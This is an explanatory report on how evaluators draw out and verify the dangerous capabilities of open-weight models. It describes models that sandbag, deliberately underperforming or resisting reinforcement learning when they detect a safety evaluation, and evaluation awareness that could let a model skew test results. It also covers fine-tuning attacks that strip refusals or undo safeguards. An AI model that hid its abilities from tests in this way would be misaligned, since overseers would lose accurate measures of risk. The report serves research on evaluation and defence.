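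Both sets of attacks leave out much of what OpenAI did to gpt-oss, including reinforcement learning and giving the model a browser and other tools. They measure how easily an attacker can restore behaviour or knowledge that a developer suppressed, mostly in models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. No one has shown that a model's results under these attacks predict how much more dangerous it would become after a long, well-funded effort to teach it new skills.

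## How can evaluators tell whether they have drawn out all that a model can do?

A low score on a test of dangerous capability has at least four explanations. The model may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and refuse to use it. Its training may have hidden the ability, so that it attempts the task but answers badly. Or the evaluators may have elicited it poorly, perhaps by giving it a faulty tool or too little time. Only the first is reassuring for an open-weight release, because anyone who downloads the model can try to remove its refusals, recover a hidden ability, or elicit it better than the evaluators did.

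No test can prove that a score is a model's true maximum, but evaluators can measure how well their methods work by trying them on a model that they know has a hidden ability. If a method fails to bring out that ability, a low score from the same method on a new model is weak evidence that the new model lacks the ability being tested.

### Password-locked models

Ryan Greenblatt and three colleagues built models for this purpose in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They say a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A reasonable prompt doesn't supply the capability itself, so a tester may ask for a translation in the manner of a professional translator but may not paste in a French–English dictionary. The capability is hidden from a tester who doesn't know any prompt that works.

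To hide a capability on purpose, they trained each model on two kinds of example:

password + problem → a strong model's answer

problem alone → a weak model's answer

The locked models had about 7 billion parameters, and on most tasks the weak answers came from a model with 1 billion. A locked model performed about as badly as the small one unless the prompt included the password, which restored its full performance, so the researchers knew exactly how much capability there was to recover. They then fine-tuned the model without using the password.

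On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems, training many times on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a one-letter answer carries little information and is easy to memorise.

Poor demonstrations limited the locked model's performance, even with more data. When a weaker model, Llama 7B, produced the demonstrations, the locked model ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below what it could do with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the evidence from Anthropic's early tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an older Claude model.

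Demonstrations from one subject usually unlocked the others, even when each subject had its own password. Demonstrations from a subject that the researchers had never locked were much less effective. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model only on harmless tasks could therefore miss an ability that stays hidden on dangerous ones.

These locks were fairly easy to undo. In a toy experiment, very small models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards. The researchers also made no special effort to help their models resist jailbreaks, so the models were a poor test of prompting.

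*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared more methods on password-locked models and a version hardened with circuit breaking. Prompting could bring out hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked on code generation. Activation steering, which adds a fixed push to the model's internal activity, failed.

A later study partly reversed the earlier conclusion about steering. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, tested eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Without any training, they recovered 94% to 101% of the lost multiple-choice accuracy by setting a few internal values to the levels they have when the model answers honestly.

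Their measurements suggest why a weaker intervention had failed. In one small model, a key value was −28 when the model was locked and +68 when it was unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the value reached roughly 31, about 61% of the way, and then rose sharply. Setting the value to 0 moved it only 29% of the way and recovered about a quarter of the lost accuracy.

On three of the models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, the method recovered 99%, 94% and 44% of the gap, but it failed against circuit breaking. It also needs a few examples of the model answering honestly, which may be hard to identify in an unfamiliar model.

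*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) calls supervised fine-tuning the most widely adopted method for bringing out hidden capability, and *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) notes that anyone with access to the weights can already use it for this purpose.

### Larger models and stronger locks

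*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a more realistic exercise that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its partners ran. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test. One team prepared five models, including two versions of Llama 3.3 70B trained to imitate a much weaker model on certain tests. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

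The second team spent 160 person-hours without permission to train the models and classified one of the five correctly. The only model it judged fit to deploy was sandbagging. Prompting sometimes raised scores, but it did so for honest models too. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train, the team classified two of the five correctly.

Training was much better at restoring sandbagging models' performance than at identifying which models were sandbagging. Training on one correct demonstration from the relevant test brought out the full ability of both sandbagging models, although the team ran out of time to try this on one of them and the researchers confirmed it afterwards. The same training raised some honest models' scores by about 10 percentage points, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding its ability.

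That ambiguity matters less for an open-weight release, because an attacker can run the same training and benefit whatever the cause of the improvement. Improvement that comes from memorising the demonstration is a bigger worry. Several models learned to play noughts and crosses almost perfectly because their opponent always made the same moves. The next section covers checks for this kind of error.

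Taylor and colleagues also trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, but scores on most tests went down. Earlier researchers had recovered hidden abilities this way, often with training data closer to the test. An evaluator who removes refusals and sees no improvement therefore can't conclude that the model has no hidden abilities. Evaluators also can't assume that the effect of training on one test will spread to others. It spread in the model that sandbagged widely, but not in the one that sandbagged only on hacking tasks.

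A few demonstrations were enough to break all these locks. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) argue that success against such easy targets is weak evidence of how well a method would work on a more capable model. They built a harder target from a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. It looks for security flaws in code but reports only those that a weaker, 8-billion-parameter model would probably find too. The table shows how many of the harder-to-find flaws each version reported.

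| Version | Simple prompt | Ten rounds of prompting | After 64 training steps on unrelated chat | After 2 training steps on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with nothing hidden | 71% | 77% | 32% | 24% |
| Password-locked | 1% | 39% | 31% | 61% |
| Hardened | 0% | 0% | 3% | 8% |

The hardened model withstood persistent prompting and brief training, but not longer training. It reported at most 14% of the harder flaws after up to 384 steps of training on unrelated chat, and 40% after 512. With more steps, its output became incoherent. Training on the task itself overcame the model's resistance much sooner, shortly after the two steps shown in the table.

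In the first row, training reduced the original model's score from 71% to 32% or less, although none of its ability had been hidden. The training answers came from the weaker model and seem to have taught the stronger one to perform worse. Evaluators should run the same training on a model they know to be unlocked, because otherwise they can't tell this damage from a lack of ability.

### When reinforcement learning has nothing to reward

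Good demonstrations may not exist for the most dangerous tasks, especially if the model is better at them than the available experts. Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, but it can't reinforce an answer that the model never gives.

A common algorithm called GRPO generates a group of answers to each question and compares their rewards. The training signal for answer *i* is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

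where rᵢ is that answer's reward, r̄ is the group's average and σ is the spread of rewards within the group. If every answer is wrong, all the rewards are equal and there is no signal. Suppose a model gives the right answer once in 10,000 attempts and the groups contain 16 answers. Only about one group in 625 will include a success. Training will then look the same as it would on a model without the ability.

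Greenblatt and colleagues saw this in their locked models. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden coding ability, because the weak model they imitated sometimes wrote working code. Reinforcement learning did worse on maths, where the weak model rarely found a solution, and it failed completely on a model trained to output random text.

In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to deliberately resist reinforcement learning. One was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that normally passed about 65% of coding tests but only 20% when it detected signs of a safety evaluation. Reinforcement learning left the lower score almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning on good answers from a 4-billion-parameter model restored full performance after about 100 steps.

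Jang and colleagues also imitated OpenAI's biology training for gpt-oss by giving a locked model a search tool and rewarding it for correct answers. When a tag marked the questions as an evaluation, the model searched more often but answered less accurately than before. Ten steps of supervised fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 80% to 98%. That run used 2,560 good demonstrations, which an evaluator may not have, and they present it only as a check that the model still had the ability.

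Combining the two methods makes sense because supervised fine-tuning on imperfect examples can get the model to make serious attempts, and reinforcement learning can then build on the best of them. According to Finke and colleagues, Ryd and colleagues (2026) recovered almost all the hidden performance of password-locked models this way, using a weaker model to supply both the examples and the grades. Nobody has reported testing the combination on the hardened model.

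There is no sign that gpt-oss had hidden abilities. But OpenAI's biology training relied on reinforcement learning, and a small gain from that alone is weaker evidence that the model had reached its limit than a small gain from both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning would have been. In cybersecurity, OpenAI also tried supervised fine-tuning and gained nothing, which makes a hidden ability less likely there.

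Fine-tuning can undo refusals, correct bad habits and restore suppressed skills, but it adds knowledge only if the training data contain it.

### Models that recognise a test

Researchers built all the sandbagging models described so far. A model might also underperform without being trained to, if it recognises a test and has some reason to do badly. Evaluators call this recognition "evaluation awareness" and usually measure it by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested.

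Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from April 2026, covers the model behind the Meta AI assistant. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed. Meta then checked whether this awareness affected the model's behaviour and found that it did in 3 of 20 evaluations. None of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or influenced the launch decision. Most of the affected evaluations used publicly available material, which may have made them easier to recognise.

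In its own tests of dangerous capability, Meta found that the model almost never mentioned being evaluated. Meta didn't find sufficient evidence of spontaneous sandbagging, and putting the model under pressure produced little sandbagging. This is fairly good evidence that the scores were honest, but the model could have recognised a test without writing that down. Meta acknowledges that a sophisticated enough model could adjust its answers to make the whole evaluation look credible, and that behavioural tests alone can't rule this out.

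Written reasoning is still worth checking while models put so much into it. In its reasoning, Finke and colleagues' hardened model named the correct flaw about as often as the original model did, but it then left the flaw out of its answer. Anyone with access to the reasoning would have noticed the omission. METR also used the model's reasoning in its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, along with test scores and what OpenAI said about the model's training and elicitation. Outsiders have to take such statements from a developer on trust.

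Evaluators can also try adding random noise to the model's weights, which might disrupt whatever suppresses an ability before it damages the ability itself. Jang and colleagues saw a temporary improvement in their locked models, but Taylor and colleagues found the method unreliable, and Le and colleagues found that it failed on all eleven of theirs. An improvement under noise is a reason to investigate further, but evaluators can conclude little if they see none.

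### Scaffolds and computing time

Evaluators can also underestimate an honest model by stopping it too soon. Each action by an AI agent uses tokens. When the agent reaches its token limit, the evaluator records a failure even if the agent was close to finishing.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the company Irregular, concluded that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do. AISI later reported, in July 2026, that models solved about 8% of its narrow hacking challenges only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and that some challenges took up to 50 million. On software engineering tasks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%.

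The benefit of extra tokens depends on the task. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, and that the gains are largest where an agent can check its own work by running code or trying an attack. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model stopped improving within the standard budget. Writing a protocol for a laboratory experiment is probably more like the medical case, since the model can't check whether the experiment works.

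Harder tasks also need larger token budgets. Across 289 software and hacking tasks, AISI found that the tokens an agent uses follow a power law in the time a human expert needs, so every tenfold increase in human time multiplies the tokens by the same factor. An evaluator can therefore use the human time to estimate a sensible budget before starting.

#### Reading a scaling plot

A scaling plot shows whether a budget was large enough. The horizontal axis gives the number of tokens, with each equal distance representing a tenfold increase, and the vertical axis gives the share of tasks solved by that point. Here are two invented models:

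| Tokens per task | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 35% | 50% |
| Model B | 20% | 45% | 46% |

Model A gains 15 percentage points with each tenfold increase in tokens and shows no sign of levelling off, so evaluators should report its result as "at least 50%". It might reach 65% at 100 million tokens if the trend held. Model B has nearly levelled off. B looks more dangerous than A at 1 million tokens, but A has overtaken it by 10 million.

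A flat line applies only to the model and scaffold that produced it. Model B may have reached the limit of its ability, or its agent may stop after about a million tokens even when more are available. The evaluator has to read the transcripts to find out which.

Performance sometimes keeps improving up to the largest token budget evaluators try, as it did when AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens on simulated networks in April 2026. A test can also be too easy to reveal a model's limit. AISI reported in May that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in its narrow hacking set, even with only 2.5 million tokens. Those tasks take a human up to 12 hours, so the scores give only a lower bound on what the two models can do.

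Large token budgets cost evaluators more than attackers. Running 100 tasks ten times each with 100 million tokens per attempt uses 100 billion tokens, which would cost $100,000 at an assumed price of $1 per million. An attacker with a single target could make one attempt of the same length for $100.

#### Choosing a scaffold

The software around a model can matter as much as the budget, but a more elaborate product isn't always better. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared the two commercial coding agents with METR's own scaffolds. One scaffold simply repeats a cycle of acting and reading the result, and another consults an advisor before each action. Neither commercial agent did better on METR's measure of the length of tasks a model can complete, at least with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

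Other tests have given the opposite result. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the findings of scientific papers, switching from the testers' own scaffold for that benchmark to Claude Code nearly doubled Opus 4.5's accuracy. Evaluators therefore can't pick the best scaffold by its reputation or its results on a different test. They can try two or three on a sample of tasks and use the strongest for the full run.

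### Sorting the failures

Transcripts of failed attempts show which kind of elicitation is worth trying next. The table gives a check and a remedy for each of four common causes of failure.

| Cause | What the transcript shows | How to check | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines, or does a safer task instead | Ask a version without refusals | Refusal removal |
| Formatting or tool error | The right answer in the wrong form, or a command that fails | Read the answer by hand, or repair the tool and rerun | A better scaffold, worked examples, brief supervised fine-tuning |
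| Early giving up | The model stops with tokens to spare, or runs out while making progress | Rerun with a larger budget | More tokens, repeated attempts, training on long tasks |
| Missing knowledge | The model works steadily towards a wrong answer | Supply the missing fact and rerun | A browser, reference documents, training on the subject |

One failure can hide another, so the evaluator has to sort again after each remedy. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks. Of the 60 failures, 15 look like refusals, 12 like formatting or tool errors, 18 like early giving up and 15 like missing knowledge. The evaluator then works through them in that order:

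| Remedy | Tasks rerun | Solved | Then give up early | Then lack knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove refusals | 15 | 6 | 2 | 7 |
| Repair formatting and tools | 12 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Raise the token budget | 18 + 2 + 3 = 23 | 10 | 0 | 13 |
| Add a browser and training | 15 + 7 + 13 = 35 | 12 | 0 | 23 |

The score rises from 40 to 77. In the first sort, the evaluator attributed 15 failures to missing knowledge, but the actual number was 35, because other problems had stopped the model before its lack of knowledge could affect the result. If the evaluator had removed only the refusals, the score would have been 46.

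Developers have begun to publish parts of such a procedure. In its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), Meta says it aims for realistic estimates of capability "under maximum elicitation". It uses up to three versions of the model: one with all the public service's safeguards, one without the external safeguards, and one that never had refusal training. The last version gives an upper baseline where the released model might refuse.

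Meta also filters out refusals and occasional errors before it calculates scores, which keeps them from counting as lack of ability. But the remaining questions may be the less hazardous ones, so it is safer to rerun the refused questions on the version without refusal training. If an error came from a crash in the testing software, the evaluator should repeat the attempt. A malformed command is the model's own mistake, but an attacker might train the model to stop making it.

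The 23 tasks still unsolved in the invented example could reflect either gaps in knowledge or a hidden ability. To check, the evaluator can fine-tune the model on a few correct demonstrations of other tasks from the same test and then try the 23 again. If the model now solves many of them, although the demonstrations didn't contain the answers, it probably had the knowledge already. If it solves none, the evaluator should train it for longer before accepting that the ability is absent. The hardened Qwen model, for example, still reported only 8% of the harder flaws after two steps of training on the task, but its resistance broke down soon afterwards.

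## How do evaluators check that their tests are not overfitted?

A test result is overfitted if it reflects the particular questions, attacks or settings the evaluators used and would not carry over to others. Heavy elicitation makes this more likely, because each extra training run or change of settings may raise the score on one test without drawing out more of what the model can do.

Overfitting can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. If evaluators train a model on material too close to the test questions, it may learn the answers without getting better at the dangerous work, so its score overstates the danger. If a developer builds a safeguard around the same attacks that evaluators later run, the safeguard may stop those attacks but few others, so the result understates the danger. If evaluators try an attack with many settings and report only the best score, that score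 is partly luck and overstates the attack's effect.

### Keeping the training data apart from the test

In machine learning, evaluators usually divide the data into three sets. They train the model on the first, use the second, called the validation set, to make choices such as when to stop training, and keep the third for the final score.

In OpenAI's hacking tests of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues used 264 challenges for training, a public collection called Cybench for validation, and professional challenges for the final test. They dropped a few Cybench challenges that also appeared in their other sets.

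Wallace and colleagues used the model's score on Cybench to decide when to stop training. A model that trains on the same 264 puzzles for long enough starts to memorise them, so its score on those puzzles keeps rising while its score on unfamiliar ones levels off or falls. In early stopping, evaluators keep the version with the highest validation score, which here was the Cybench score. That score is probably a little too high because they chose the version for its peak score, but they did not use the professional challenges to make the choice. They also left the trained model out of their high-school and college-level results because it had already seen those puzzles.

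The model could also copy answers through its web browser, because people often publish solutions to hacking competitions. The team had o3 search for every website that held solutions or source code for the challenges, repeated the search a few times, and blocked every site it found. The team also blocked any page containing the hidden text that solves a challenge, and most pages containing a challenge's name. They did not see the model cheat through the browser.

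Blocking websites does not prevent a model from using solutions that were in its training data. The challenges came from public competitions, so gpt-oss may have been trained on some of the answers, which would make its score too high. The blocks themselves may have made the score too low, because a site with solutions to old puzzles may also explain general techniques. An attacker with a new target would have no solution to copy but could still read those explanations.

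Writing new questions is a more reliable way to keep answers out of the training data. For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI asked scientists with doctorates to write out laboratory procedures that they had used themselves and that were not available online. A procedure from a publication qualified only if the scientist had significantly changed several steps. For each procedure, the scientists wrote three questions in which someone performs a step incorrectly and the experiment goes wrong. They submitted more than 100 procedures, and OpenAI kept 52 after quality checks. Twelve independent experts answered one question on each procedure to set the human baseline, and the models were tested on the same 52 questions.

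New questions take a lot of expert time, so tests like this tend to be small, and chance has more influence on a small test. Statisticians measure that influence with the standard error, which is the typical gap between a measured score and the score on an unlimited supply of similar questions. For a model that answers *n* questions once each and gets a share *p* right, it is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

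OpenAI can be fairly sure that gpt-oss had not memorised the answers to TroubleshootingBench, but less sure of the exact score. The benchmark has 52 questions, so a score of 36%, roughly the expert baseline, has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points.

### The ProtocolQA problem

OpenAI had more trouble keeping its biology training separate from its biology tests, partly because its reviewers asked for the two to be more alike. METR urged the company to train on data resembling ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in published procedures and seemed likely to decide whether a model counted as High. This was sensible advice for elicitation, because a model may fail a test for lack of practice at that kind of task, and an attacker with a particular goal would train on examples close to that goal. But the more the training data resemble the test, the harder it is to tell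 whether the model has learned to find errors in procedures generally or only the sort of errors in this test.

The procedures that o3 altered for this training came from the internet, and ProtocolQA also uses published procedures, so the same one could appear in both. The team also trained on another part of LAB-Bench, the collection that includes ProtocolQA, and on a tacit-knowledge dataset made with Gryphon Scientific, a company that helped create two of the four tests. This does not prove that any test question leaked, but Wallace and colleagues describe removing overlapping challenges only for the hacking sets and mention no similar check in biology.

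According to METR, the original version of ProtocolQA, which OpenAI later corrected, had also overestimated performance. OpenAI needed to rerun every model on the corrected version because its argument for release relied on gpt-oss scoring below o3. If it had corrected only the gpt-oss score, o3's inflated score would have made gpt-oss look weaker, and so less dangerous, by comparison.

TroubleshootingBench partially checks whether training on ProtocolQA has overfitted the model. It tests a similar skill, using procedures that could not have been in the training data. If training raises only the ProtocolQA score, the model has probably learned something specific to that test. If both scores rise, it has probably become better at finding errors.

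The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below the experts on both tests, so any overfitting was too small to change that result. Overfitting would have raised the model's scores, so falling short even after training on data close to the test is stronger evidence that it is below expert level. If gpt-oss had beaten the experts on ProtocolQA alone, the result would have been harder to interpret, because OpenAI would have had to work out whether the model was dangerous or had just overfitted to the test.

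### Recovered and newly taught knowledge

Removing duplicate questions may not be enough, because a fact in the training data can help a model answer a question that looks quite different. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) describes an experiment designed to deal with this problem when testing whether unlearning removes facts from a model or only hides them.

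They began with facts that are independent of one another, meaning that knowing some of them doesn't help anyone guess the rest. For example, knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 gives no clue that Pac-Man came out in 1980. They then

1. applied an unlearning method to the whole set of facts,
2. fine-tuned the model on four-fifths of them, and
3. tested it on the remaining fifth.

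The fine-tuning data contain no information about the facts in the final test. If the fine-tuned model answers the test questions correctly, the answers must have stayed in its weights, and the fine-tuning only made them accessible again.

Deeb and Roger tried this mainly on Llama 3 8B, with 628 questions for fine-tuning and 157 for the test. They compared each unlearned model with the original:

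recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning / accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning

For knowledge from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods tested, provided the unlearning had not badly damaged the model's other knowledge. The methods had therefore hidden most of the facts rather than removing them.

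Guessing keeps the recovery rate above zero on a multiple-choice test. With four options, a model that had lost every fact would still get about 25% right. If the original model scored 70%, that would count as a recovery rate of 36%. An 88% rate is well above that level, but a 40% rate might mean that the model had recovered none of the lost facts.

#### Checking the split

The method works only if the facts are independent, so Deeb and Roger created a set of independent facts by inventing names and giving each a random year of birth. They took a model that had not been trained on any of these birth years, fine-tuned it on four-fifths of them, and tested it on the rest. The highest score they could get was 31.2%, not far above guessing. If a model that has been through unlearning scores much higher on the held-back birth years, the information must have been in its weights before the fine-tuning.

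Real questions needed more work because WMDP, the public set of questions on hazardous knowledge, contains many near-duplicates and groups of questions built from the same template. Deeb and Roger took the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions, removed the template questions, and used software to discard any that were too similar to another. Their similarity limit was strict, and only 785 questions remained. Most of the discarded questions were probably fine, but losing them did less damage than letting answers leak would have.

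An early mistake by Deeb and Roger shows that a little leakage can change a test's result. In the first version of their birthday set, a few names appeared twice with different birthdays, and fine-tuning seemed to recover the birthdays after every unlearning method. They replaced the duplicate names after a conference reviewer asked about them. With the corrected set, fine-tuning could no longer recover most of the birthdays after two of the three methods.

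In the corrected result, those two methods removed the birthdays fairly well, but the model had learned them through fine-tuning shortly before the unlearning. The same methods failed on facts from the model's original training. Evaluators who teach a model invented facts and then test whether a safeguard can remove them may therefore get a result that doesn't apply to what the model learned earlier.

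The split suits separate facts, but a skill such as programming or finding errors in a laboratory procedure is hard to divide into parts that share nothing. Deeb and Roger also warn that failing to recover facts doesn't prove they are absent. Each fact could be hidden in a different part of a model's weights, so that exposing some would not expose the others. They tried to build a model like this, whose answers concealed some birthdays but gave others. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy on the concealed birthdays from 35% to 83%, so the method worked in that case.

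For a release decision, newly taught knowledge can be as dangerous as recovered knowledge, although the attacker has to find the material himself.

### Questions with giveaway answers

A model can do well on a multiple-choice test without knowing the subject, because the wording of the options often reveals which one is right. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 25% for guessing at random.

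Before testing their filtered models, O'Brien and colleagues gave three other language models the answer options without the questions, and these models scored between 50% and 55%. One of them had training data that ended before WMDP came out, so it could not have memorised the answers. O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions, out of 1,273, that all three models got right and kept the other 868 for their main multiple-choice test. The table shows how much difference this made.

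| Model | All questions | The 405 removed | The 868 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

The unfiltered model seems to have much more knowledge when scored on the full test than on the 868 questions alone. It beat the filtered models by 17 to 24 percentage points on the 405 removed questions, but by only about 9 points on the rest. The removed questions therefore probably depend on knowledge as well as on clues in the wording, since someone who knows virology can often spot the one true statement among four without seeing the question. Dropping them removes an easy source of false gains, but it may also hide some real knowledge.

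Practice with the multiple-choice format can also raise a score. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on 98,764 multiple-choice examples from general subjects, after removing any that their biology blocklist caught. Both models gained about 2 points on the 868 questions. The gap between them did not change, so the filtered model's low score did not come from unfamiliarity with the format. In other work with these models, a gain of about 2 points after training on hazardous biology could therefore come entirely from practice at multiple-choice tests.

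Another experiment in the same study also produced a false gain. The researchers had Claude rewrite the hazardous biology papers with incorrect information and mixed the result into the training data. They hoped to further reduce the filtered models' knowledge, but the models' scores rose on several tests. False statements shouldn't teach a model true ones, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that text resembling biology writing helped the models exploit weaknesses in the questions.

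An evaluator could train one copy of the model on the hazardous material and, as a control, train another for just as long on harmless questions in the same format. If both copies' test scores rise equally, the scores may have risen without any increase in dangerous knowledge, or the harmless training may have exposed knowledge that a safeguard had suppressed. To tell these apart, the evaluator can repeat the harmless training on a version of the model without the safeguard.

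Evaluators can also check by hiding the answer options. When O'Brien and colleagues disturbed the internal activations of their filtered models, the multiple-choice scores rose surprisingly far, but the scores with hidden options did not. They suspect the attack brought out general tricks for choosing among options. An evaluator who ran only the multiple-choice version might have reported a successful attack on the filter.

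### Harmful answers from a damaged model

Evaluators can also overfit to a grader. TamperBench, by Hossain and colleagues, uses a harmfulness score that rewards convincing answers whether or not they would work. A search for the highest score can therefore select a model that complies with every request but has little ability to answer correctly.

When the researchers chose the most harmful result of fully fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, without any other condition, the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test, had fallen from 59% to 18%. Most questions on that test have ten options, so 18% is not far above guessing. The model looked extremely harmful by the main measure, but it would have been of little use to an attacker.

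The 10% limit on lost general ability excluded such cases, since it required Qwen3-8B to keep a score of at least 53%. When Hossain and colleagues relaxed the limit to 20%, harmfulness scores rose further, most of all for two of the smaller Qwen models. A model's harmfulness score therefore depends partly on how much loss of general ability the evaluator accepts.

They also checked whether their two main measures agreed with others across 48 combinations of model and attack. Attacks that raised the harmfulness score also tended to raise scores on three other safety tests, with correlations from 0.54 to 0.71, which is reasonable evidence that the search had not just exploited one grader. When an attack cut the MMLU-Pro score by at least 10%, scores on four other tests, covering mathematics, coding, conversation and following instructions, usually fell by at least 10% too. But changes in MMLU-Pro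 had no clear relation to changes in LAB-Bench, the collection of biology research tasks. Evaluators worried about biological weapons should therefore also measure ordinary biology skills directly.

The limit on lost general ability can make a model look safer than it is, because someone who wants help with one dangerous task may not care if the model has forgotten history and law. Hossain and colleagues accept that a successful attack need not preserve general ability, but treat the limit as a practical safeguard. Evaluators can report the best result with and without the limit, then read the more damaged model's answers to see whether they still make sense.

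### Attacks the developer has not prepared for

A safeguard can overfit to the attacks used to test it, just as a model can overfit to test questions. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* describes more than 20 attacks on the TAR defence in each of three fields, but the team that built the defence also chose the attacks. TAR later failed when Qi and colleagues made small changes to those attacks.

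Developers can divide attacks into three sets, as they do with questions: one for training the safeguard, one for adjusting its settings, and one held out until the design is final. The held-out attacks need to differ in kind from the rest. If the developer trained against full fine-tuning at five learning rates, a sixth learning rate is a weak test, while LoRA, abliteration or fine-tuning on harmless text would reveal more. The held-out attacks also have to be as strong as a real attacker's. After Hossain and colleagues tuned the Booster defence against a weak attack, it looked effective but offered almost no protection against a strong one.

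A held-out attack is an independent test only until the developer uses the result to change the safeguard. If the safeguard fails and the developer repairs it, passing the same attack shows that the repair stopped that attack. The developer then needs a new attack to find out whether the repair also stops others.

An outside team has less reason than the developer to want the safeguard to pass, but it needs access to the weights. Deeb and Roger recommend that researchers publish their defended models and code so that others can test them. Releasing a model's weights can't be undone, however, so a developer who wants outside test results before release has to share the weights privately first.

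#### Repeating an attack with new seeds

A random seed is a number that fixes the random choices in an experiment, such as the order of the training examples. A single run uses only one seed, so its result can be misleading, as with TAR and RepNoise.

*Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) gives another example, using an attack that disturbs a model's internal activations. The table shows one measure of the attack's success rate on two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, with three seeds.

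| Seed | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| 45 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 48 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

The instruction-tuned model looks much more resistant than the base model with seed 42, which the researchers used for all their main results, but less resistant with seed 48. The researchers did not consider the variation substantial, and a second measure of success hardly changed between seeds. But anyone using the measure in the table to decide which model was safer would have needed more than one seed.

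### Luck in the best score

Evaluators try many settings because a badly chosen one can make a weak safeguard look strong. But the best of many scores will usually be too high, even if the questions are fair and the grader makes no mistakes.

Suppose an evaluator attacks a model with 40 different settings that all work equally well. Each attacked model would get 50% right on an unlimited supply of questions, but the test has only 500. The standard error is

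√(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) ≈ 0.022

or 2.2 percentage points. Most of the 40 scores will fall between about 48% and 52%, but a few will land further out. If the errors are independent and follow the usual bell curve, the highest of 40 scores lies on average 2.16 standard errors above the true value:

2.16 × 2.2 ≈ 4.8 points

The evaluator would report a score of nearly 55% and name the setting that achieved it, although all the settings were equally good. The table gives the average size of this error, in percentage points, for other numbers of settings and questions.

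| Settings tried | 100 questions | 500 questions | 2,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 40 | 10.8 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 5.6 | 2.8 |

Going from 40 settings to 100 makes the error only slightly larger. Using a small test makes it much larger.

In practice, the errors are not independent, because every attacked model answers the same questions. If the test happens to contain many easy questions, all 40 scores go up together, which doesn't help any one setting to win. Only the differences between the models' errors affect the ranking. If the correlation between any two models' errors is ρ, the average excess shrinks to

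2.16 × standard error × √(1 − ρ)

With a correlation of 0.75, the overestimate from picking the highest-scoring setting falls by half, to 2.4 points. It shrinks further if one setting is much better than the others, since that setting will usually score highest without luck.

The same thing happens when evaluators save a model at many points during training and report the highest score. Forty settings with ten saved versions each give 400 chances for a lucky result, but far fewer than 400 of those chances are effectively independent because neighbouring versions are so alike.

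Deeb and Roger chose the best of six learning rates and six epochs using the test facts themselves. With so few questions, that choice could account for much of the gap between 31.2% and 25% in their birthday check. It affects their main finding less because they chose the original model's settings the same way, so the numerator and denominator of the recovery rate would be too high by similar amounts.

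Hossain and colleagues also report the same scores that they used to pick the best of 40 trials. Luck on this scale can't explain why every model they attacked became much more harmful, but it matters more when two attacks have similar scores. Their three strongest attacks had average scores within 0.03 of one another. Each attack had 40 trials per model, so luck probably helped them all about equally.

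#### Testing the winner again

To remove the error, evaluators can test the winning setting on questions that were not used to choose it. In the invented example, the winner would score about 50% on 500 new questions, and its apparent advantage would disappear. If new questions are too expensive, evaluators can split the existing ones in half before the sweep, choose the setting on one half, and report its score on the other. With 250 questions in each half, the standard error rises to 3.2 points, but choosing the best setting no longer inflates the reported score.

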